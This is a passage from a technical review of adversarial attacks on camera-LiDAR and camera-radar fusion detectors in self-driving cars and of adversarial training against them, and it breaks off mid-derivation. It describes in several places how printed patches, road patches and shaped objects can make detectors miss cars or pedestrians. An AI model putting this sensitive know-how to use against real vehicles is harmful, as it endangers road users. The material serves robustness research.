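# Single-Sensor and Joint Multi-Sensor Adversarial Training for Autonomous-Vehicle Perception

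## How fusion detectors and adversarial training work

Self-driving cars find other road users with object detectors, which are neural networks that use sensor data to list nearby cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Most of these cars carry cameras together with LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance), radar or both. A detector that combines two or more sensors in one network is a fusion model. Like nearly all neural networks, these detectors are vulnerable to attackers, who can make small, deliberate changes to the input that cause the detector to miss a car in plain view or draw its outline in the wrong place. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection, trajectory prediction, LiDAR perception and lane segmentation among the tasks at risk.

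The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the detector's inputs during training so that it learns to give the right answer anyway. When a detector uses two sensors, they can attack either one or both. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is the main direct comparison of these options on driving data. The subject is still thinly studied. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers on machines that act in the physical world, lists the fragility of multi-sensor perception among the overlooked problems.

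### One street, two sensors

Picture a narrow street. A white van stands at the kerb 20 metres ahead, and a pedestrian is stepping out from behind it.

The camera records a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. This is enough to tell a coat from a van door, but the camera judges distance poorly because a small van nearby and a larger one further off can fill the same pixels. The LiDAR sends out laser pulses and records each reflection as a point in three-dimensional space. The van's rear becomes a flat patch of points, and the pedestrian becomes perhaps a few dozen points. According to *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), LiDAR locates things very accurately (to about 2 centimetres for the unit on their cars), but its data are sparse and carry less information about what an object is than camera images do. Radar reaches further and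 measures speed directly, but its returns are even fewer and less precise. A sensor channel is the part of a detector's input that comes from one sensor.

For each object it finds, the detector outputs a box, a class such as "van" and a confidence score such as 0.93. The box is a rectangle on the image for a 2D detector, and a cuboid in the scene with a position, width, length, height and heading for a 3D detector.

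### Where the two channels meet

Early fusion joins the channels at the network's input. Wang and colleagues project every LiDAR point onto the camera image and fill the gaps from the nearest point, so that each pixel gets a depth. A second map records how far each pixel lies from the point that supplied its depth. A pixel on the van's door now holds five numbers instead of three, and an ordinary image detector, YOLOv4, takes all five at its first layer. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) describes a method that works in the other direction, PointPainting, which attaches labels computed from the image to the LiDAR points.

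In late fusion, as Wang and colleagues define and test it, each channel first passes through its own feature extractor, a stack of layers that turns raw data into a grid of numbers summarising each region. One stack processes the van's colour and lettering, and another processes its flat rear at 20 metres. The network then joins the two grids and passes them to shared layers that draw the boxes. Many authors would call this "middle" fusion, and *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) reserves "late" for two complete detectors that are combined only at the decision stage.

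Many newer detectors combine features in a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground as seen from above, which Wang and colleagues would class as late fusion with a shared map. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for this approach in *BEVFusion*. Projecting LiDAR onto the image distorts geometry, so the pedestrian and the van's edge become neighbours even if metres of road separate them. Painting the LiDAR points leaves most camera features unused, since with a 32-beam scanner fewer than 5% of them match any point. BEVFusion therefore moves both LiDAR and camera features onto the map. The network flattens the LiDAR features straight down onto the grid. For the camera, it estimates a probability for each of 118 possible depths, spreads each image feature along its line of sight in proportion to those probabilities, and pools the features that land in each cell. If the depth estimate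 is good, most of the van's camera features end up in the cells that hold its LiDAR points. Further layers then correct small misalignments. Since the depth estimate itself comes from the image, an attacker who changes pixels can affect both the camera features and where they land on the map.

### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an adversarial example as an input with a small, intentionally worst-case change that leads a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. The paper explains that a network sums many weighted pixel values, so slight shifts to every pixel, each in whichever direction does harm, accumulate even though each one is too small to notice.

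Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the correct answer, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

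The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. For LiDAR, the attacker moves points instead, and the budget $\gamma$ is in metres. Wang and colleagues trained their YOLO-based detectors with $\varepsilon = 2$ in pixel intensity and $\gamma = 0.3$ metres.

Suppose a toy detector takes two pixels, computes the score $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$, and outputs "car" when $s$ is positive. For pixel values (0.50, 0.40), on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is 0.2, so the detector outputs "car". To lower the score, the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the input becomes (0.40, 0.50) and the score drops to −0.3, so the detector no longer outputs "car". The drop of 0.5 is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes, 3 + 2. Images with a million pixels are so easy to attack because this sum includes many more weights.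 For a linear model like this one, no attack that changes each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ lowers the score more than FGSM does.

Real networks are nonlinear, which we can model with the score $s = 3x_1 + 50(x_2 - 0.44)^2 - 1.3$. The clean input scores 0.28, so it is still a car. FGSM follows the slope at the starting point and again jumps to (0.40, 0.50). This overshoots the minimum of the curve in $x_2$, at 0.44, so the score only falls to 0.08 and the input is still a car.

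Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids this by taking several small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputing the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ clips the result back inside the budget. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the toy input moves to (0.46, 0.44), where the slope in $x_2$ is zero, then to (0.42, 0.44), and then to (0.38, 0.44), which $\Pi$ clips to (0.40, 0.44). The score is now −0.10 and the detector misses the car, whereas FGSM failed with the same budget.

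### Training on attacked inputs

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$, among the allowed changes $S$, that increases the network's loss the most. The outer part searches for weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data.

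In one training step on the street scene, the training program takes the frame with its labelled boxes, holds the weights fixed, and runs PGD on the input for several iterations. It then computes the detector's loss on the attacked frame against the original labels, since the van has not moved, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. For the next frame, it computes a new attack against the updated weights. A detector's loss has several parts, so the attacker must also choose which to target. Wang and colleagues chose the part that penalises misplaced boxes.

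Treating the attacked frame as ordinary training data is sound if the attack finds the worst case, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that PGD comes close. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which has held up only fairly well. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), networks trained against PGD, with their weights averaged over time, kept 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, under a 50-step PGD attack, but 50% under AutoAttack, a stronger battery of attacks.

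The other drawback is the bill. An attack with $N$ steps needs about $N$ times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

### The single-step shortcut and how it fails

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, cut that cost to about two ordinary passes over the data. Their fast adversarial training starts the attack at a random point inside the budget, takes one FGSM step, and clips. The details matter a great deal, as their CIFAR-10 results at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ show:

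| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 1.25ε, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 2ε, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The zeros are the result of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network becomes something like the bent toy detector, resisting the one-step attack but failing against any attack that takes smaller steps. The training log shows no sign of this. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained the plain one-step method and watched accuracy under PGD fall from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch (one pass over the data), while the training attack kept failing and clean accuracy rose. Pan traced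 the collapse to the weights drifting along a path where the training loss stays within 7.5% of its level but robustness falls by about 70% or more, so training does almost nothing to reverse the drift. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when robustness on held-out data drops. It worked in every run of a purpose-built method but not on plain FGSM training, where the average also drifts.

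Wang and colleagues hardened their fusion detectors with random-start, single-step adversarial training, which can give erratic results. Over three CIFAR-10 runs by Pan and Yao, its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 43.1% with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 50.5% and 0.2 points for PGD training with averaged weights, which took 3.7 times as long. So when a hardened fusion detector does badly, the cause may be the choice of sensor or the single-step method. Wang and colleagues tested their detectors with PGD, so an outright collapse would show up in their scores, but it would look like a failure of the training regime rather than of the single-step method.

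### The cost on clean data

Even when adversarial training works, it usually lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs, known as clean accuracy. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a drop for every adversarial training scheme for object detectors that it reviews. The drop can be large. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), three epochs of plain adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of two networks that recognise places from photographs by 9.5 and 6.9 percentage points. A gentler method lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4 points in the same three epochs. Plain training went on to reach higher peak robustness, but with about three times the loss of clean accuracy.

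*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises the leading explanation. Some patterns in the data predict the right answer well but change under tiny perturbations, and a network that stops relying on them loses useful information. In the street scene, a faint texture might help the network distinguish the pedestrian's coat from the van. An attacker can erase that texture with an imperceptible pixel change, so a hardened network cannot rely on it.

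### Scores and datasets

A detector can miss real objects or report ones that aren't there, so it is judged on both precision and recall. Precision is the share of output boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Suppose the detector gives the real pedestrian a confidence of 0.58 and mislabels a reflection in the van's window as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.40. AP for pedestrians on this frame is 1. If an attack lowers the real pedestrian's confidence to 0.30, below the reflection's, AP falls to 0.5, even though the detector still outputs the correct box.

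Benchmarks differ in how they match predicted boxes to true ones. Most use intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Caesar and colleagues instead use the distance between box centres on the ground, because a slightly misplaced box around a small object such as a pedestrian may not overlap the true box at all. They average the results over distance cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

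Their nuScenes detection score (NDS) mixes mAP with five errors, measured only on matched boxes: position, size, heading, speed and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives the formula, where mTP stands for each of the five errors averaged over classes:

$$\text{NDS} = \tfrac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{\text{mTP}} \big(1 - \min(1, \text{mTP})\big)\Big]$$

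BEVFusion scored 68.5% mAP and 71.4% NDS on the nuScenes validation set in 2022, compared with 59.6% mAP for a strong LiDAR-only detector and 41.6% for a camera-only one. If an attack halved BEVFusion's mAP and left the other error terms in NDS unchanged, NDS would fall only to about 54%, so robustness results reported in NDS can understate the loss in mAP.

Most of the driving experiments use one of three datasets. KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe and released in 2012, pairs front-facing camera images with LiDAR and labels only the objects in the frontal view. Waymo Open, from 2019, has about a thousand scenes from the United States, labeled with about 12 million 3D boxes. nuScenes, also from 2019, has a thousand 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR.

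The min-max formula is almost the same for a fusion model, except that $x$ now has two parts, the camera image and the LiDAR points, and the choice of $S$ determines which of them the attack can change. During training, the attack could change the van's pixels and leave its LiDAR points clean, move the points and leave the pixels clean, or do both in the same step.

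## Which sensor is the weak point before any hardening

The camera is usually the easier sensor to attack in an unhardened fusion model, but the weaker sensor can differ between detectors even under the same kind of attack. Which sensor is weaker also depends heavily on what the attacker can change. Researchers have studied three threat models, or sets of assumptions about the attacker's abilities, and a result from one may not hold in another.

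### Three threat models

In a one-channel attack, the attacker changes only the image or only the LiDAR points. A fusion model's single-source robustness is its performance under such an attack.

In an independent two-channel attack, the attacker changes both inputs, each within its own perturbation budget, and the two changes don't have to match. Writing $x_C$ for the camera image, $x_L$ for the LiDAR points and $f$ for the detector, the attacker solves

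$$\max_{\|\delta_C\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\; \|\delta_L\|_\infty \le \gamma} L\big(f(x_C + \delta_C,\; x_L + \delta_L),\, y\big)$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the attack changes only the image, and with $\varepsilon = 0$ it changes only the LiDAR data. An attacker with both budgets can always leave one unused, so the best two-channel attack does at least as much damage as the best one-channel attack.

In a shared-object attack, the attacker puts an object into the scene, such as a box on the van's roof, and both sensors record it. The attacker now chooses a shape $s$ and a colour pattern $c$, and has no direct control over pixels or points:

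$$\max_{s,\,c} L\big(f(x_C(s, c),\; x_L(s)),\, y\big)$$

The box's shape affects both the LiDAR returns and the camera image, while in the simulations described below its colour affects only the image. A bulge that shifts the LiDAR returns in a way that misleads the detector also changes the box's outline and shading in the image, which may spoil the effect of the colours. The attacker can therefore change the image alone but not the LiDAR returns alone. LiDAR beams also leave the sensor at fixed angles, so an object can change how far a beam travels but can't move the resulting point sideways. These constraints favour attacks through the camera, whatever the detector.

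*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) criticised earlier work by Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik for changing the two inputs independently, because such changes may not be possible in the real world. Wang and colleagues object in turn that the attacks Tu's team used are "highly visible", and both complaints are fair. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that camera noise, measured in brightness, and lidar noise, measured in metres, have no common scale. A finding that the camera is weaker therefore applies only at the noise budgets the researchers picked. Attacks that use a shared object at least expose both sensors to the same object.

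### Does a second sensor protect the first?

Wang and colleagues found that fusing image and LiDAR data made a detector more robust to attacks on either one. On clean Waymo data, their early fusion model scored 0.361 mAP and their late fusion model 0.350, against 0.322 for the same detector with only the image and 0.238 with only LiDAR. They then attacked one channel at a time, either across the whole input or only inside cars' bounding boxes. In all four cases, the fusion models kept a higher mAP than the single-sensor model that relied on the attacked channel. The gains were largest for early fusion under full-image attacks and for both kinds of fusion under LiDAR attacks. The test set had only 202 frames, but the pattern mostly repeated on KITTI.

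Tu and colleagues, who reached a more pessimistic conclusion, simulated an object on a car's roof and optimised one shape and colour pattern to work on every car in a dataset. They attacked MMF, a fusion model that extracts features from the image and the LiDAR points separately, projects the image features into 3D, merges the two and draws boxes on a map of the ground. They used KITTI and XENITH, a dataset that a fleet of self-driving cars recorded in North American cities. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the car under the object or reported at least one object that wasn't there. To attack a single sensor, they optimised the object against that sensor's input alone, although the object still appeared in both inputs.

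| Detector and attack | Success on KITTI | Success on XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-only detector, object aimed at LiDAR | 33.23% | 32.60% |
| Fusion model, random object | 7.64% | 9.17% |
| Fusion model, object aimed at LiDAR | 10.11% | 15.33% |
| Fusion model, object aimed at image | 28.43% | 49.59% |
| Fusion model, object aimed at both | 34.68% | 49.76% |

On XENITH, adding the LiDAR to the attacker's targets gained almost nothing over the image alone. On KITTI it gained about six points.

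The two studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Tu's fusion model resisted LiDAR attacks much better than the LiDAR-only detector did, as Wang and colleagues also found. The conclusions differ because the baselines do. Wang and colleagues compared a fusion model with an image-only model under the same image attack, where the addition of clean LiDAR is almost certain to help. Tu and colleagues started from a LiDAR-only detector, which has no image to attack. Adding a camera cut the success of LiDAR attacks by more than half, but it also opened a second route of attack that was worse than the original one on XENITH. Adding LiDAR to a camera-only car therefore improves its protection, but adding a camera to a LiDAR-only car may reduce it.

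Several other differences between the experiments probably matter, including the task. Wang and colleagues drew 2D boxes on the image, where the camera is the natural main sensor and the LiDAR-only model is a poor fallback. MMF places boxes on the ground, where LiDAR measures position directly. This explains each team's choice of baseline, but not why the image was so weak in Tu's results, since a detector that draws boxes on the ground should rely more on LiDAR.

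How much of the input each attack can affect explains more of that. Wang and colleagues let the attacker shift any LiDAR point by a small distance. Tu's object adds points above the roof and leaves most of the car's own points in place, so the detector still receives a car-shaped cluster. The object's effect spreads further in the image because each feature in a deep network summarises a wide patch of pixels, so the object can corrupt features outside its own outline.

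The projection step adds another weakness. MMF attaches image features to LiDAR points by projecting the points onto the image, and an error of a few pixels can link a pixel on the object to a point far behind it. The detector then reports cars in distant places where there are none. Some misalignment occurs even without an attack, because the camera takes its picture in an instant while the LiDAR is still rotating. On XENITH, 11.77% of the attacks aimed at both sensors produced a false object, and Tu's team found false objects much harder to train away than missed cars.

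The last difference is how the detector represents LiDAR data. The dense depth map that Wang and colleagues used smooths out part of any shift. They also tested AVOD, an older fusion detector that turns the points into a bird's-eye-view map, which preserves each shift completely. AVOD was very vulnerable to attacks on both sensors, and more so on LiDAR, so they halved the LiDAR budget $\gamma$ to 0.15 metres when they trained it. Their YOLO-based early fusion model barely reacted to LiDAR attacks on the same dataset, apparently because it made little use of LiDAR.

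*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, among LiDAR-only detectors, large models that divide space into small cubes (voxels) are more susceptible to shifted coordinates than those that divide it into vertical columns (pillars). It also reports that recent models are as vulnerable as their predecessors.

### Pixel noise against BEVFusion and TransFusion

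MMF and AVOD predate the bird's-eye-view fusion models that now do best on nuScenes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked two stronger models, BEVFusion and TransFusion, in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*. BEVFusion proposes objects only after merging the camera and LiDAR features, while TransFusion proposes them from LiDAR features alone and adds the image afterwards.

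Their mAP on the nuScenes validation set fell as follows when ten-step PGD perturbed the images and the LiDAR input stayed clean. FCOS3D, the most robust of the study's five camera-only detectors at these budgets, is included for comparison.

| Detector | Clean | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.2% | 48.7% | 36.2% | 28.3% |
| BEVFusion | 68.5% | 30.7% | 19.1% | 7.5% |
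| FCOS3D (camera only) | 29.8% | 9.3% | 5.2% | 1.2% |

Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that the fusion models are more robust than camera-only ones. But BEVFusion's LiDAR-only baseline stays at 59.6% because changes to the pixels can't affect it, and a perturbation of one brightness level out of 255 pushed both fusion models well below that. So Tu's result that adding a camera can make a detector worse under attack also holds for newer models on a different dataset and under a quite different attack.

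The result also depends on the strength of the attack. Under single-step FGSM with ε = 8, BEVFusion scored 50.6%, compared with 7.5% under PGD, and its FGSM score was higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 2. This is the same overshoot seen in the bent toy detector, on a larger scale. A researcher who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that the LiDAR was protecting the model.

Fusion detectors also hold up well against ordinary image damage, such as a dirty lens or a noisy sensor. With random Gaussian noise on the images, BEVFusion still scored 63.4% and TransFusion 65.9%, while BEVFormer, the most accurate camera-only detector in the study, dropped from 37.0% to 16.5%. Fusion protects much less against noise chosen by an attacker.

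Zhu and colleagues also attacked the point clouds alone, and then both inputs at once, at combinations of four image budgets and four LiDAR budgets. With only the points perturbed, the ranking reversed and BEVFusion did better than TransFusion. With both perturbed, BEVFusion tended to do worse. They attribute this to BEVFusion's greater dependence on images when it proposes objects, so an image attack hurts it early and also weakens its resistance to the LiDAR attack. TransFusion has the opposite problem, since its proposals rely only on the points. This comparison between detectors doesn't establish which sensor is weaker within either one, because that would again require a way to equate changes in brightness with shifts in metres.

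The bird's-eye-view map may be part of the problem, because it covers all the ground around the car, including large empty areas where an attack can create false detections. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in BEVFormer, which also builds such a map. The attack raised activity in empty areas of the map, and the detector reported many objects there. The attack changed the underlying image features about as much as it did in a similar detector without a map, so the extra damage to BEVFormer must have arisen after feature extraction.

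Zhu and colleagues then replaced noise with patches, small areas where the attacker can set pixels freely. Patches covering 10% of each object, optimised separately for every object in every frame, cut BEVFusion to 29.1% and TransFusion to 46.5%. With one patch shared across a whole category of objects, BEVFusion scored 61.4% and TransFusion 65.0%. Real-world attackers are closer to the second case because they can't redesign a sticker for each frame.

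### Attacks through the camera alone

A flat printed patch is about the simplest physical attack, and it is a one-channel attack, since it changes colours and leaves the surface's shape alone. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, tested such patches against six fusion models on nuScenes scenes. They explain why clean LiDAR doesn't cancel a corrupted image with a one-layer example. Suppose a fused feature $c_i$ is a weighted sum of image features $a_j$ and LiDAR features $b_k$, and the attack changes one image feature by $\Delta_1$:

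$$c_i' = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \sum_k w'_{ik}\,b_k + w_{i1}\Delta_1 = c_i + w_{i1}\Delta_1$$

The LiDAR terms are unchanged, but the error still reaches every fused feature in which $a_1$ has nonzero weight. The damage depends on how much weight the network gives the channel and how far the attacker can move that channel's features. A channel that matters little for clean accuracy can still be the weak point if its features are easy to move.

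Cheng and colleagues offer some evidence that cameras can be the weak point even when they add little accuracy. They collected published scores showing that fusion models get most of their accuracy from LiDAR. DeepInteraction, which exchanges information between the two sensors through attention layers, scored 69.2% mAP with LiDAR alone and 69.9% with cameras added. Fusion models' performance also dropped far more when the team replaced LiDAR points at random than when it replaced pixels. Yet a one-metre-square patch on the back of a car lowered DeepInteraction's confidence in that car from 0.658 to 0.110.

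All six models failed this test. On average, confidence in the patched car dropped from 0.728 to 0.156, while detection of everything else in the scene stayed the same. Confidence dropped more for the camera-only BEVFormer, from 0.955 to 0.095, so fusion helped a little.

They also put a 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the road rather than on an object, 7 metres ahead of the car. It did not affect four of the six models. The other two are both called BEVFusion, because two teams published under that name in 2022. The mAP of the Peking University version fell from 0.824 to 0.353, and the mAP of the MIT version, which is the one this report calls BEVFusion, fell from 0.886 to 0.553. These scores come from part of a single scene, so only the drops are meaningful.

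Among these models, the image feature extractor, which has nothing to do with fusion, determined whether a patch on the road could hide a pedestrian. The two vulnerable models use Swin, a transformer that lets distant parts of the picture influence one another. Three of the unaffected models, DeepInteraction, TransFusion and UVTR, use ResNet, a convolutional network that works mostly with local detail. When Cheng and colleagues retrained the MIT version with a ResNet to check the extractor's effect, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects themselves.

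Their results also reverse the ranking from Zhu's study, where BEVFusion was much weaker than TransFusion under pixel noise. With a patch on the target car, TransFusion's confidence fell by 89% and the MIT BEVFusion's by 69%, the smallest drop among the six models. The test used one scene of 260 frames, half of them to make the patch, so the exact order may not hold in a larger test. Still, the reversal suggests that noise across all six camera images and a patch on one car expose different weaknesses.

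Cheng and colleagues also tested the road patch on real pavement. They photographed three volunteers standing where the pedestrians stood in a nuScenes scene, then combined the photographs with the original LiDAR data. With the patch in place, the Peking University model's average confidence in the three people fell from 0.672 to 0.217, even though the LiDAR data had clean points for all three.

### One object, opposite weak points

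Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of the two channels in *AdvMTO*. They inserted a simulated traffic cone into nuScenes recordings and optimised its colours and shape to hide it from the detector. They tested DeepInteraction and the MIT version of BEVFusion, limiting colour changes to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 and surface shifts to 10 centimetres for both. They measured the detector's highest traffic-cone confidence within a metre of the inserted cone.

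They then fed the detector the finished cone's image, its LiDAR returns, or both, using the clean cone's data for the other channel when only one was attacked. This separates the image and LiDAR parts of a shared-object attack, which an attacker couldn't do on a real road.

| Input from the adversarial cone | BEVFusion confidence | DeepInteraction confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.543 |
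| Image only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| LiDAR only | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

The altered image lowered BEVFusion's confidence by 16% and DeepInteraction's by 91%. The altered LiDAR data lowered them by 46% and 33%, respectively. BEVFusion's weaker sensor was the LiDAR and DeepInteraction's was the camera, under the same kind of attack with the same limits.

The test gave the LiDAR attack more chances to do damage than the camera attack. Both detectors combine the current LiDAR sweep with nine or ten earlier ones, and Cui and colleagues replaced the data in all of them, but they replaced only the front camera's current image. This imbalance can't explain why the two detectors came out in opposite order, since both were tested the same way.

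Earlier sweeps further constrain shared-object attacks, because a real cone would appear in them too. When Cui and colleagues added the cone to the current sweep only, BEVFusion's confidence in the unaltered cone was just 0.327, and the attack seemed to lower it by 0.136. With the cone placed correctly in every sweep, the drop was 0.263. A simulation that omits the cone from earlier sweeps can therefore underestimate an attack's effect by about half.

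Cui and colleagues also ran their own version of MSF-ADV, an older attack that changes an object's shape but not its colours. It barely changed BEVFusion's confidence, which went from 0.473 to 0.472, while their own shape-only attack lowered it from 0.443 to 0.243. Testing only the older attack would have made BEVFusion seem robust to changes of shape. Against DeepInteraction, however, the older attack was stronger. They have so far tested only simulated cones, and whether a manufactured one would behave the same way is an open question.

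### Camera and radar

Radar has had far less attention. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes, two for object detection and three for depth estimation. They corrupted one sensor at a time, either applying one of eight kinds of blur and lens distortion to the camera images or altering the radar data by falsifying distances, removing points or adding ghost points.

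The camera was clearly the weaker sensor. The strongest Gaussian blur cut the mAP of both detectors, RADIANT and CRN, by about a quarter. Radar distance errors of 200% cut their mAP by 4% and 8%. Removing 70% of the radar points hurt CRN even less, and adding 10% ghost points slightly improved both detectors' scores. For one of the depth models, Gaussian blur multiplied the average error by about five, while the worst radar corruption raised it by 13%.

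Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the models use radar. The detectors typically find candidate objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a candidate and weight those by confidence. This filtering discards most false radar points, but it also limits how much the radar can help when the image fails, which is why the camera attacks work so well.

This evidence is weaker than the study's title suggests, because none of the corruptions was optimised against the models. They are closer to the dirty lens than to PGD, and Zhu's results show that the effects of those two can differ greatly. There is also no way to equate a blur of a certain width with a distance error of a certain percentage. The study establishes that these models rely on the camera, but their performance against an attacker who searches for the worst possible radar points remains untested.

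### How much depends on the detector and how much on the attack

The weak sensor depends on both the detector and the attack. Three of these studies tested different attacks on the same detector, BEVFusion. Noise on its camera images nearly eliminated its ability to detect objects, and a patch on the road made it miss objects across much of a scene. A recoloured traffic cone barely affected it, but a reshaped one did substantial harm through the LiDAR. Cui's experiment kept the attack fixed and varied the detector, and the weak sensor switched from LiDAR to camera.

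When nothing else is known, the camera is still the better guess for the weaker sensor. It was weaker in MMF, DeepInteraction and all five camera-radar models, and an attacker can target it with a printed sheet. The clear exceptions are AVOD and, when the attack uses a traffic cone, BEVFusion. Both place LiDAR data on a bird's-eye-view map, where a shifted point keeps its displacement. This is a plausible common cause, but two cases are too few to confirm it, and no study has tested one detector under all three threat models with the same data and scoring. If only one sensor can be hardened, the camera is the better choice for DeepInteraction, but the choice for BEVFusion depends on the expected attack.

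## What each training objective asks of the model

An engineer who knows which sensor is weaker still has to decide whether to attack one fixed sensor during training, both sensors together, or either sensor but only one at a time. Each choice gives a different training objective, and the same detector trained on the same data can end up relying on its sensors in very different ways. A linear model small enough to solve by hand shows why.

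### Three ways to write the loss

Single-sensor adversarial training attacks one channel and leaves the other clean. For the camera, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_C\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_C + \delta_C,\; x_L),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Joint adversarial training attacks both channels in the same step:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_C\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\; \|\delta_L\|_\infty \le \gamma} L\big(f_\theta(x_C + \delta_C,\; x_L + \delta_L),\, y\big)\Big]$$

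Wang and colleagues write the single-sensor and joint objectives as one formula, which includes a list of attacked sensors and requires the changes to all other sensors to be zero. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the joint version as the typical objective for models with any number of inputs, and criticise most existing methods for attacking every input indiscriminately.

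Worst-single-source training comes from Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*. They argue that sensors tend to fail separately, since darkness blinds a camera but not a LiDAR. They also argue that nobody should trust a detector that copes with camera faults but collapses under any LiDAR fault, because some conditions will fool it every time. Their loss, MaxSSN (maximum single source noise), corrupts one sensor at a time and keeps the largest of the resulting losses. An appendix replaces the random noise with an attack:

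$$\min_\theta \; \max\Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta_C} L(f_\theta(x_C + \delta_C, x_L), y)\big],\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta_L} L(f_\theta(x_C, x_L + \delta_L), y)\big] \Big\}$$

In this form, the outer maximum is taken over each sensor's average loss across the data, which protects against a slightly weaker attacker than one who can choose a sensor for each frame. Suppose attacking the camera causes losses of 10 and 0 on two frames, while attacking the LiDAR causes losses of 0 and 10. Each sensor's average is 5, so the worst-single-source loss is 5, but an attacker who chooses a sensor for each frame causes a loss of 10 on both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, addressed this stronger attacker for image classifiers facing several kinds of noise, using a "max" strategy that trains on the worst attack for each input. Kim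 and Ghosh's training algorithm compares losses batch by batch, which falls somewhere between the two.

The allowed attacks can be plotted as a region, with the size of the camera change on one axis and the size of the LiDAR change on the other. Single-sensor training covers a line along one axis, worst-single-source training covers the lines along both axes, and joint training covers the whole rectangle, including both lines. A detector's joint loss is therefore at least as high as each of its single-sensor losses, but the detector with the lowest joint loss does not necessarily have the lowest worst-single-source loss.

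A joint attack needs about as many gradient computations as a single-sensor attack, because one backward pass gives the gradient for both the pixels and the points. Worst-single-source training needs a separate attack on each sensor, so with two sensors it needs about twice as many gradient computations.

### Clean data fixes only a sum

Kim and Ghosh assume that the correct answer $y$ is a weighted sum of three quantities:

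$$y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3$$

Only the camera measures $z_1$, only the LiDAR measures $z_2$, and both measure $z_3$. The paper suggests thinking of $z_1$ as colour, $z_2$ as depth, and $z_3$ as whatever indicates that an object is there. For a van at the kerb, these might be its white paint, its exact distance, and the presence of something van-sized.

The fusion model receives $z_3$ twice, once from each sensor, and gives each copy its own weight, $g_1$ for the camera's and $g_2$ for the LiDAR's:

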